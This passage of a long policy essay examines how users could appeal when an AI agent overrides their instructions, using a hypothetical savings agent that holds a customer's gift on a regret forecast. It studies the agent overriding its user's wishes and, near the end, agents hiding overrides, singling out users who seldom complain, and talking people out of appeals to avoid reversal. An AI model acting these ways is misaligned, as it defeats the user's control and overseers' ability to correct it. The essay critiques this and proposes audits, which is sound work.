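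Courts have not set an official percentage for the standard. One New York definition requires proof of a "firm and settled commitment" in circumstances like those at issue. The company's evidence looks weak under that definition. The woman's January message was about saving in general and did not mention her brother or his rent, much as Cruzan's remarks did not mention feeding tubes. Surveys of other people who gave money to relatives are not evidence of her commitments. To meet the standard, the company would probably need evidence of something she said or did in a similar situation, and proof that its forecasts are reliable.

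That proof does not require much data. Suppose the company let through 175 payments that it had forecast an 80% chance of the customer regretting, and customers later regretted 140 of them. The company could be about 95% confident that the true rate of regret for such forecasts was at least roughly 75%, its own threshold for holding a payment. A company with thousands of customers could collect this evidence in a few months. If it has not done so, the uncertainty should not be held against the customer.

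The woman and the company should share the burden of proof. The woman should have to show that she gave the instruction, which the agent's log will usually confirm, and mention facts that only she knows, such as her promise to her mother. She should not have to prove the promise with documents or show that she will never regret the gift. The company should have to prove that it had authority, that its forecast was sound, that asking her would not have been enough, and that it told her about the hold, because it has the records on all of these points and she has only until Friday.

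## Who hears the appeal

The woman in the savings example needs someone who can review the hold on her 6,000 euros and lift it by Friday. She could ask the agent again, take the company to court, or try one of several options in between, but the company whose decision she is disputing runs all the fast ones.

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Cost to her | Access to the override record | Power to bind the company |
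|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | None | Seconds | None | Full, if the company supplies it | Only if the company lets it release payments |
| A second model | Little, if the company picks it | Seconds | None | Full, if the company supplies it | Only if the company lets it release payments |
| An employee | Little, unless in a separate unit | Hours to weeks | None | Full | Yes, if the employee has authority |
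| An outside dispute body | High | About two months | Little or none | Whatever the company hands over | None, under current EU platform law |
| A regulator | High | Often years | None | Can demand it | Yes, through orders and fines |
| A court | High | Often more than a year | Lawyers and fees | Can order disclosure | Yes |

The entries for dispute bodies come from social media, where such bodies already decide thousands of cases a year.

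### Asking an AI to check an AI

Running the same model again on the same record tests only whether its answer varies at random. If it returns 80% both times, the company still doesn't have an independent second opinion. A second run is more useful if the woman can add a fact, such as the promise to her mother. But a chat model might change its answer just because she pushed back, and then the appeal would only delay her pressing "send".

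A second model might reach a different decision. In the invented override record, 13 of 20 comparable models would have held the payment. If one of those 13 made the decision and the company picked another of the 20 at random to review it, the chance that the reviewer would send the money is 7 in 19, or 37%, so her appeal would depend partly on which model was picked. The company could release the payment whenever the second model disagreed with the hold. That would cost almost nothing and catch many arbitrary holds, though it would miss any mistake that all the models share.

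Neither kind of check counts as human intervention, so if Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the company must still offer her a person.

### Review inside the company

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has some of the most detailed rules on internal complaints. It covers online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to reverse a moderation decision without undue delay if a complaint shows that it was wrong. The platform must give the user reasons for its answer and tell her how else she can challenge the decision. It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

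Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that "supervise" seems to let staff oversee the complaints system without examining every complaint. On that reading, a model could review a user's complaint with only general oversight from a manager. The GDPR's right to human intervention is harder to read that way.

Article 20 does not help the woman, because an agent that declines to make a private payment is not moderating a post. But the case against Meta shows how a complaints system can be of little use. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has now made a binding commitment to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

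The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* gives a different account, saying that Meta has let users add context to appeals since 2023. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80% of the people appealing added context. Both accounts could be true if the earlier feature mainly let users choose from set reasons. Set reasons would be nearly useless for appealing an AI's override of a person's wishes, because no developer would think to list reasons as personal as a promise to one's mother.

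By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic let people appeal the loss of their accounts through an online form. Reviewers of these appeals consider whether the user broke the company's rules. The woman broke none and still has her account, so they would find nothing to reverse. To handle appeals against overrides, a company would have to show its reviewers the override record and give them the power to release a payment.

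CPD UK's *Complaint Handling Obligations in Data Protection Law* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act requires controllers to handle data protection complaints, which the original UK GDPR did not. A British customer who thinks a company misused her data to predict her regrets could therefore also complain to the company, even if the override was too small to count as a significant decision.

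Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes a stronger form of internal review for decisions with serious consequences. A private company would set up an appeal unit that is structurally separate from the rest of the business, and people who lost there could go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Abiri adds several conditions:

- The company publishes short deadlines, and its silence does not count as a refusal.
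- Reviewers have guaranteed access to what they need, including material about the model where the decision depends on it.
- The company does not get to choose which cases the reviewers may hear.
- Reviewers answer the person's substantial points, and a public register shows outcomes and any rules that changed as a result.

Abiri leaves the exact arrangements to each country and sector. For the savings agent, separation should at least mean that reviewers do not report to the team that built the forecast and their pay does not depend on how much customers keep in their accounts.

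The proposal aims at legitimacy, which Abiri defines as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. This aim is risky because procedure can create that belief without protecting people. Abiri cites research in China in which orderly legal procedure, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents. A company could likewise win acceptance with polite letters and firm deadlines while reversing almost no decisions. Abiri warns against appeals that are only for show. An outside auditor could check for this by re-deciding a sample of closed appeals and comparing the results.

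### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists expertise and financial independence from platforms among the conditions for certification. A body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* from the Czech regulator CTU. Users pay little or nothing. The decision does not bind the platform, and users can go to court at any time.

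Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of these bodies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), a user fills in a short form, and the centre checks that it can hear the case and asks the platform for the disputed content. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default. In the year to March 2026, a decision took 65 days on average.

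Demand has grown quickly. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and decided more than 16,800. It could review the content in nearly 5,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 74% of them, so thousands of bad decisions had stood until an outsider reviewed them. People choose which decisions to dispute, so 74% is not the platforms' overall error rate.

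In another 10,000 cases, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. A default win does little for the user, since nobody has examined the dispute and the platform can ignore the result. Most of these cases involved suspended accounts. Platforms have started to share more in suspension cases, and the centre's reviewed decisions on them rose from about 10 in May to nearly 100 in September. Google, however, supplied only two of the more than 850 pieces of content the centre requested.

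Access would be a worse problem for overrides. Someone whose post has disappeared usually remembers what she wrote, but the woman has never seen the forecast about her. The simplest solution would be for the company to send her the override record with the notice of the hold, so that she could forward it to a dispute body.

The lack of binding power also matters more at some companies than at others, because the value of a non-binding review depends largely on the company's willingness to cooperate. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo both work. Platforms handled 64.9% of cases in line with User Rights' view, including cases where it agreed with them from the start. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got what they wanted 69% of the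 time from TikTok and less than 7% of the time from Meta.

Many disputes also end before anyone rules on them. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* reports that Meta frequently lifted bans after BBC journalists asked about them. Some users apparently only needed a person at the company to read their case, and they should have been able to get that without a broadcaster's help.

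Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, says that platforms will pay for decisions that go against them. A similar rule for AI agents would give companies a reason to override people less often. But the fee should not depend on who wins, or the dispute body would have a financial reason to side with users.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike DSA dispute bodies, the Oversight Board makes binding decisions and hears very few cases. Meta created it to review decisions about posts on its platforms and promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money already committed if it dislikes a decision.

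The Oversight Board cannot hear every appeal, according to its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* also lists an expedited review for exceptional situations with urgent consequences, but one family's rent would be unlikely to qualify.

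Meta's Oversight Board issued its first major decision on account bans in 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, the Board upheld Meta's ban on an Instagram account with 70,000 followers after threats against a journalist. It also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had lost their accounts without an explanation, an appeal or any human involvement. The Board recommended that Meta let users explain themselves in writing and tell them when it uses AI to penalise an account.

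Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations but need not adopt them. According to the Board's five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. An earlier figure of 74%, from an annual report (Oversight Board, 2026), is less impressive than it looks because it also counts recommendations in progress and those that Meta says it already follows. The Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

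A board like this could review one held payment and recommend that the company stop acting on forecasts about family gifts. That might help thousands of later customers, but the board would be too slow and selective to handle ordinary appeals.

### Regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can demand the record and bind the company, but they are slow. The Commission opened its case about Meta's complaints system in April 2024, and the company's commitments became binding 31 months later. The complaint that led to Uber's fine dates from 2020. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took an average of 16.7 months to finish a case (ECJ, 2026). Questions from national courts, which produced both *SCHUFA* and C-203/22, took an average of 16.9 months, in addition to the time spent in national proceedings.

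These bodies are therefore better suited to changing the rules than to getting one payment released. The woman's rent problem will be long over by the time a court decides who the controller of an override is, but every later customer could rely on the decision.

### Deciding afresh or deferring

A reviewer also needs a *standard of review*, which sets how much weight to give the first decision. A reviewer who decides *afresh* examines the evidence and reaches an independent conclusion. One who *defers* asks only whether the first decision was reasonable and, if it was, leaves it in place even if a different one would have been better.

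EU asylum law requires courts to decide appeals afresh. EUAA's *Data analysis of decisions on asylum applications and recognition rates* (2026) explains that an appeal must include a full examination of both the facts and the law. When American courts review agencies, they allow them considerable discretion on policy, but since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024), the courts decide for themselves what powers a law gives an agency.

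The standard the reviewer applies can matter even more. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, while the Oversight Board also considers Meta's values and human rights commitments. If the savings company's policy is to hold any payment above 1,000 euros that the customer is forecast to have a 75% chance of regretting, a reviewer who can apply only that policy has to uphold the decision, however careful the review. An appeal against an override needs a standard from outside the company's policies, starting with what the customer agreed to.

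People usually defer to a decision-maker who has special expertise, saw the evidence at first hand or holds a public mandate. None of these reasons justifies deferring to the company on authority or procedure. Anyone can read the sign-up terms to see whether the woman agreed to holds, and the reviewer can check procedure against the log. Reviewers should therefore decide both questions afresh. They should also decide disputed facts afresh, because she often knows more about them than the company does. The same applies to proportionality, because nobody needs a model of her values to see that the agent could have asked first.

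The forecast is the difficult part to review, because the model has processed two years of her messages and the reviewer may have ten minutes. A reviewer who replaced the model's 80% estimate with a personal impression could easily do worse, since even relatives often mispredict what a patient wants. Reviewers therefore have a reason not to make their own forecasts, but that doesn't mean they should trust the company's.

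A reviewer can assess the forecast without guessing what she will want next week. The reviewer can check whether the company's past forecasts were accurate, whether this one used the right facts, and whether it covered her regret at not helping. If the forecast fails these checks, the hold has no support and her instruction should stand. If it passes, the reviewer can accept the 80% estimate and ask whether it was high enough to justify a hold.

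Expertise does not help a reviewer decide which conditions of reflection to assume. If the company prefers a few quiet days at home and the woman would trust an afternoon at her brother's flat more, the reviewer should defer to her, because the conditions are supposed to be those under which she would trust her own judgement.

### A button instead of an appeal

If the reviewer defers to the woman, she could reasonably ask why she needs a reviewer. A button marked "send it anyway" would restore her instruction in seconds. It would also fit OpenAI's published rule on predicted regret.

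For most overrides, the best appeal available is a button that lets the person go ahead after reading a warning. The company might object that this defeats the purpose of the override, since some people will press the button and make a mistake. But they will have read the warning first, and a friend who warns an adult hasn't failed them if they go ahead anyway. Companies' forecasts about individuals are also too unproven to justify more than a warning.

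The appeal process has to be easy to find. Before its commitments to the European Commission, Meta made people click between 11 and 20 times to report illegal content and urged them to consult a lawyer first. It has agreed to put the reporting tool within two clicks and remove emotionally manipulative language. A company that made a user click through six screens about her retirement to reach the release button would be overriding her wishes by wearing her down.

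The button fails when the person pressing it is not free to choose. A fraudster on the phone can tell her where to tap, and the payment would then be his choice. If the company sees specific signs of this, such as a new account and a caller who will not let her hang up, an employee should speak to her alone before the money is sent. A prediction that she will regret the payment should not count as a sign, because the company could then disable the button whenever it disagreed with her.

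The button also fails for someone who lacks the capacity to make the decision. The man with dementia could press it and set off alone for his old home, whereas a human reviewer could consider whether he could travel safely with his daughter. The gambler has capacity, so his button could start working in the morning, if he chose that delay.

She also cannot waive other people's protection. The agent should refuse to pay a gang that defrauds pensioners, even if she repeatedly tells it to. But a company could be tempted to justify an ordinary override the same way, for example by saying that it held her gift to protect her husband's retirement. A reviewer should decide afresh whether anyone else really faces a harm that the company is entitled to prevent.

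Even if the button works, it changes only one payment. She still needs an appeal to correct the forecast, and an outside body or regulator may have to deal with a threshold that affects thousands of people.

The urgent disputes would then be about when the company may disable the button. Abiri's condition that a company must not choose which cases reviewers hear is essential in these disputes. Outside bodies are too slow to release a payment by Friday, so a separate internal unit would have to decide within hours. An outside body could later check a sample of the unit's decisions, including those where the unit agreed with the company that a customer was under pressure but the customer insisted she was not.

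## What happens while an appeal is pending and after it succeeds

Suppose the company has disabled the release button, and the woman in the savings example appeals on Tuesday. The following Monday, an employee decides that the agent should have sent the 6,000 euros. Her brother's rent was due on Friday, so the decision comes too late to help him much.

*Suspensive effect* means that a decision does not take effect while an appeal against it is pending. Defaults vary between legal systems. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an official decision, with exceptions such as demands for public levies and urgent police orders, according to the State of Brandenburg. Austria has a similar default, and Rajal, Klein and Üblagger explain in *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) that it is meant to stop possibly unlawful decisions from having effects that are hard to reverse. At the Unified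 Patent Court, which hears European patent disputes, an appeal does not suspend an order unless an exception applies, such as an obvious error (Bardehle Pagenberg, *Court Of Appeal, December 2, 2025, Procedural Order*, 2025).

Suspending an override during an appeal can give the person everything they asked for before anyone has considered their case. If a city orders a man to demolish his garage, suspending the order only keeps the garage standing until someone decides the appeal. But suspending a hold on a payment means sending the money, and the company could fairly object that this decides the appeal in the customer's favour. Keeping the hold until Monday, however, decides it in the company's favour, so one side has to bear the risk of a wrong interim decision.

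### Hearings before and after benefits stop

American courts have had to allocate this risk when the government stops someone's benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents on welfare. If the city thought someone was no longer eligible, it sent her a letter explaining why and gave her seven days to request a higher official's review in writing. If that official agreed with the city, her payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing only afterwards, and if she won, she would receive the money that had been withheld.

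The Court held that the hearing had to take place before welfare was stopped, because stopping it during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to an impartial decision-maker and question witnesses. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, many of whom could never repay it. The majority accepted that this would cost money but thought the recipient had more at stake.

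Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. An agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It told him why and let him reply in writing before his benefits stopped, but he could have a hearing only afterwards, and a decision would have taken more than a year. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that this was constitutional. His test weighs three factors:

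1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much extra safeguards would probably help.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so Powell expected most recipients to have other resources or to qualify for other help. He thought a hearing would add little to written reports from doctors who had examined the person, and that holding hearings and paying benefits in the meantime would be expensive. He also relied on back pay, which would give a successful recipient all the money he had missed. But back pay a year later would not have returned the Eldridges' house. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that they lost it to foreclosure after the benefits stopped, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

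### The three factors in the savings example

Neither case binds a private company, because constitutional due process applies only to governments. But a legislature or company could use the *Mathews* test to decide whether an agent should hear from its user before or after it holds a payment.

The woman's private interest is control over her savings and the chance to pay her rent on time. She will not go hungry while she waits, so her need is less severe than a welfare recipient's. She may also be able to pay through her bank, much as Eldridge might have drawn on other resources. But once Friday has passed, the company can no longer get her rent paid on time, so a late payment is a worse remedy for her than back pay is for someone who can manage until it arrives.

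The risk of error is high. The company has never checked whether its 80% forecasts are accurate, and this one used a savings balance of 7,000 euros when she has 70,000. Eldridge saw a summary of the evidence and could answer it before he lost anything, but the agent held her payment without asking her. One question would probably have revealed the missing zero, so an extra safeguard would be valuable.

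The company's interest is much weaker than the government's was. A government that keeps paying benefits during an appeal spends public money it may not recover, whereas the savings company would be sending the customer's own money. Asking her a question costs the company almost nothing. Having an employee hear her appeal within hours costs more, but the company can avoid most of that expense by releasing the payment.

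She should therefore be heard before the hold takes effect, even under the test the Court used to rule against Eldridge. Her agent had the deadline on file, so it could have treated urgent payments differently without slowing down the rest. This answers the company's possible objection that most payments are less urgent than hers and that Powell wanted procedures to suit typical cases, not rare exceptions.

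### A default rule based on what can be undone

The comparison of harms that sets an agent's threshold also applies during an appeal, but only permanent harm should count, because a reviewer can correct the rest later. If one of the two choices does no permanent harm, the accuracy of the forecast does not matter. A default rule can therefore start by asking whether following the stated wish can be undone and whether the override can be undone. These questions are usually easier to answer than what the person would want on reflection.

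| Can the wish be undone? | Can the override be undone? | Example | Default during the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joining a gym that allows free cancellation and always has places | Carry out the wish |
| Yes | No | Booking the last seat on a flight, with a full refund available | Carry out the wish at once |
| No | Yes | Deleting ten years of family photos, with no deadline | Delay briefly and ask |
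| No | No | Sending the 6,000 euros on Friday afternoon | Offer partial compliance, otherwise carry out the wish |

When following a person's wishes and overriding them can both be undone, as in a dispute over a gym membership, neither does lasting harm, and the person's wishes should prevail while the appeal is pending. In other cases, only overriding them could do lasting harm. If the agent refuses to book a refundable seat, someone could miss her last chance to see her dying father, but if it books the seat and she changes her mind, she can get her money back.

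The photo example best supports a *cooling-off delay*, a short wait before an irreversible action. British law allows something similar when a bank suspects that a payment is fraudulent. According to EMM Legal's *The new payment services amendment regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the bank may delay the payment no longer than necessary, and at most until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. Even that limit would be too long in the savings example, because if the woman gave her instruction on a Tuesday, the fourth business day would be Monday and the rent would be late. A delay should end while the person can still get what she asked for, even if the general rule allows more time.

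Her payment also moves from one row of the table to another between Tuesday and Friday. On Tuesday she may be unable to recover money she has sent, but the agent can still reverse its hold, so a delay of a few hours might be reasonable. By Friday afternoon, sending the money and holding it are both close to permanent. If losing the flat would be more than four times as bad as making a gift she regrets, an 80% forecast that she will regret it cannot justify the hold, even if she had agreed to holds.

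*Partial compliance* means carrying out part of a wish while the rest is in dispute. The agent might offer to send 2,000 euros on Friday if the landlord would accept that and wait for the remainder. The agent needs her agreement first, because sending less without asking would be another override. If the landlord wants the full rent, the agent should send it all.

A company could abuse the rule by calling every purchase irreversible. It should have to publish in advance which categories of purchase it treats as irreversible, and a purchase should count as reversible if refunding it costs a few euros.

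### Blocks that last through the appeal

Some blocks need to stay in place during an appeal. *Goldberg* recognised that officials may act first and hold a hearing later when the public faces harm, for example by seizing food unfit to eat.

Singapore goes further by letting police restrict the bank account of someone they believe is being scammed, even if she wants to pay. The order stays active during an appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, according to *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Rajah & Tann Asia notes that each order lasts up to 30 days and that police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can apply for money to pay bills and daily expenses, which is another form of partial compliance.

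Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense for scams, because suspending it would let the scammer collect the money before the appeal is decided. The police have also used the power sparingly. In *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), the minister reported that the police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026 and lifted one. A company that blocks payments because it predicts ordinary regret is not protecting the customer from a criminal, and it could block thousands of payments a day, so it should not get the same exception. If a gambler chose to delay his own bets, the delay could reasonably stay in place during an appeal.

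### Remedies after a successful appeal

If the woman's appeal succeeds, the company should ask whether she still wants the money sent before carrying out her original wish. If she wins on Monday, her brother may already have borrowed the rent, and she might prefer to send him less or nothing. The company should also correct the balance and stop using the rejected forecast, or the agent could hold her next gift for the same reason.

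Compensation can cover some of the loss, though it cannot restore a lost flat or a missed last visit. HM Treasury (2024) made banks liable for any charges and interest a customer has to pay because the bank delayed a payment over suspected fraud, whether or not the payment eventually goes out. According to the explanatory memorandum published by Better Regulation, this does not cover "loss of chance", such as gains from an investment that the customer could not make in time. A similar rule for overrides would not protect the brother in the savings example, who would probably have to pay the late fee but is not the customer. The company should pay his fee too.

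If a faulty connection to one bank dropped a zero from the woman's balance, it may have done the same to hundreds of other customers. The company should search its override records for that connection, rerun the affected forecasts and tell everyone whose payment it would not have held with the correct balance. It should not wait for them to appeal, since they may not know that their balances are wrong.

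A *precedent* is an earlier decision that binds later ones. Suppose the reviewer rules that a general message about saving more money does not justify holding a particular gift. If that ruling binds the company, the next customer does not have to win the same argument. A ruling in the company's favour should not bind other customers in the same way, because they did not take part in the case and may have different values.

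Precedents are risky if the company simply gives them to a language model as examples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with refund requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The model approved the request in none of six tries when it was given three very similar cases marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. Across 65 borderline requests, changing only the recorded decisions raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points.

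One wrong appeal decision could therefore spread to many similar cases. Yao and colleagues also found that the facts of past cases had the opposite effect to the decisions. When the model saw past cases without their decisions, it was 26 points less likely to approve a new request if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison. The researchers tested having a model decide each stored case again from its facts before reusing it, which is a sensible check. A written rule with reasons would be safer still, because a reviewer can see whether it applies.

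A company can also distort precedents by choosing which appeals reach a decision. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models a lower court that learns a rule from a higher court's decisions. In the simplest version, the lower court copies the decision in the most similar past case. The paper shows that someone who chooses which cases to bring can steer the rule the lower court learns, and may even gain by bringing a case they are sure to lose.

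Suppose reviewers would release every gift below 10,000 euros and uphold every hold above that amount. The company settles most appeals by quietly releasing the money, so reviewers decide only two, releasing a gift of 500 euros and upholding the hold on one of 11,000. A system that copies the nearest decision would hold the woman's 6,000 euros, because 6,000 is closer to 11,000 than to 500. Reviewers would have released her gift, so the system has learned the wrong rule from two correct rulings. Counting settled appeals as decisions against the company would remove most of the advantage it gains by settling.

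### Learning from appeals

A successful appeal should change the system as well as the payment. In the savings example, it might go through these steps:

1. The reviewer enters the result and the ground for it in the override record.
2. The company corrects the balance at its source, so that later forecasts use 70,000 euros.
3. Staff look for other customers with the same error.
4. Developers add the case to the tests that a new version of the agent must pass.
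5. Some weeks later, the company asks the woman, if she is willing, whether she regrets the payment.

The ground for an appeal matters because an appeal for lack of authority can succeed even if the forecast was right. A developer who labels such a case "no regret" would train the model to predict who wins appeals rather than what people value. Only the last step provides evidence about regret, and that evidence is imperfect.

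Customers could also challenge the forecasts for a whole group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a model that anyone can contest by identifying a group for which it is wrong. The procedure uses separate data to estimate the group's share of the population multiplied by the average error within it. If the result is far enough from zero, the challenge succeeds and the procedure corrects the model. For example, suppose 5% of customers have helped the same relative before, and the model gives them an 80% chance of regret when only 50% regret the payment. The result is 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.80), or −0.015. A challenger would need access to outcomes for many customers, so an association or auditor could use this procedure more easily than the woman.

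Retraining becomes misleading when only some people appeal. Suppose an agent overrides 1,000 requests, customers appeal 100 of the overrides, and reviewers reverse 70. The company can accurately report that reviewers overturned only 7% of its overrides, and a critic can accurately report that it lost 70% of its appeals. Neither figure measures the error rate, which could be anywhere from 7% to 97% because nobody has checked the other 900 overrides. The two sides in *Mathews* had a similar dispute over reversal rates, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which cases they counted.

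Appealed cases also tend to be unusual. In *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021), a model that predicted the results of disputes was 96% accurate when nobody appealed, 88% after one appeal and 80% after two. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in online commerce and found that the 19 successful ones needed an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. The second sample is small, but both results suggest that a model trained mainly on appeals would learn from harder cases than it usually handles.

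Treating silence as agreement is worse, because some groups appeal less than others. Suppose half the overrides are wrong among both younger and older customers. If 40% of the younger customers with wrong overrides appeal and win, but only 5% of the older ones do, the company will record error rates of 20% for younger customers and 2.5% for older ones. A model trained on those figures would learn to override older customers more freely, although it was wrong about them just as often.

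*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) addresses a related problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some people. It uses differences between decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges. A company could create similar differences by randomly assigning customers a threshold of either 90% or 75%. Payments with forecasts between 75% and 90% would then go out for customers with the 90% threshold, and the company could ask them whether they regretted those payments.

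### How a system could avoid being overturned

Low reversal rates look like a sign of good decisions, so a developer might reward an agent for them. But the number of reversals is the product of four things:

reversals = wrong overrides × share noticed × share of those appealed × share of appeals won

The reward rises when any of these falls, so training could favour an agent that hides its overrides, for example by softening an email instead of refusing to send it. Training could also favour overriding people who seldom complain, which a model could learn from past appeals without anyone intending it. It could also favour talking people out of appealing.

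Studies from 2026 suggest that the last of these is feasible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems changed people's political views by 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

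The AI's advantage seemed to come from making more factual claims, accurate or not. People barely noticed when claims were false, since the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with their sense that the other side had made things up. An agent could do the same to the woman by giving her many figures about family loans that she has no time to check before Friday.

People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they thought an AI could not change its mind. Someone who believes that about her agent may also see little point in contesting its decision.

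There is good evidence against the most alarming conclusions about AI persuasion. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view whenever the topic arose moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations, Kalla concludes in the abstract that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

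AI persuasion is more worrying in appeals than in politics because a customer who wants her money released may have to talk to a chatbot if the company sends complaints there, whereas a voter can ignore one. The effect also doesn't need to last to do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an agent that delays the woman's appeal by just three days makes her miss her deadline. None of these studies tested whether an AI could talk someone out of a complaint, so the size of that effect is unknown.

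An agent should still be able to give its reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An agent may remind the woman that she wanted to save more, but it should not tell her that appeals rarely succeed if customers win 70% of them.

### Checking overrides that nobody appealed

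The most useful countermeasure is to audit a random sample of overrides that nobody appealed. In the example with 1,000 overrides, suppose an auditor checks 100 of the 900 unappealed ones and finds that 30 were wrong. That suggests about 270 wrong overrides, in addition to the 70 that reviewers reversed. The estimated error rate is 34%, give or take about eight percentage points, instead of the 7% the company reported.

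The auditor should draw the sample from the separate logs of instructions and actions, not from the agent's own list of overrides. The auditor also needs to contact the customers, because the file will not mention a promise to the woman's mother. Comparing appeal rates between groups could then show whether the agent overrides some people more because they complain less.

Audits can also remove the incentive to hide errors. If an audit catches only one in 20 hidden errors, the penalty for each one it finds must be more than 20 times the penalty for an error a customer successfully appeals. Otherwise, an agent or company could still do better by hiding its errors.

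To stop an agent from talking people out of appeals, the company should keep it out of the process. The appeal button should work without a conversation with the agent, and the agent should make its case only in a short, fixed notice. The debating experiments support a length limit, because the AI did no better than coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. If someone withdraws an appeal after chatting with the agent, an auditor should be able to read the conversation.

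Warnings can make chatbots less persuasive, depending on what they disclose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label stating that it was an AI. When people also saw its goal and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a more general warning, that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, also gave some protection.

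Telling the woman only that she is talking to an AI would therefore do little for her. The company should also tell her, if it is true, that it measures the agent by how few of its decisions are overturned. Even with that kind of disclosure, about half of the persuasive effect remained in the experiment, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the disclosure's accuracy depends on the company's honesty. Changing what the company rewards would protect her better than a disclosure would.

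## Whether human review can keep up

Human review is useful only if reviewers have time for it. To estimate how many reviewers a company would need, assume that its agents have one billion users, users appeal 2% of overrides, each appeal takes 20 minutes to review, and a reviewer works 150 hours a month.

reviewers = overrides per month × share appealed × hours per appeal ÷ 150

One reviewer can decide 450 appeals a month. If the agents override 1% of users once a month, they make 10 million overrides, users file 200,000 appeals, and the company needs about 440 reviewers. If the agents override every user once a week, users file about 87 million appeals a month, and the company needs about 193,000 reviewers.

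An agent could reach the weekly figure without accessing a bank account, through small changes such as softening emails or ordering smaller desserts than requested. People would probably appeal fewer than 2% of these changes, but even a 0.2% appeal rate would require 19,000 reviewers.

### How a backlog grows

The exact answer in the smaller case is 444.4 reviewers, so a company that stopped at 440 would fall slightly behind. Its reviewers could decide 198,000 of the 200,000 appeals that arrived each month, and the other 2,000 would have to wait. After *t* months:

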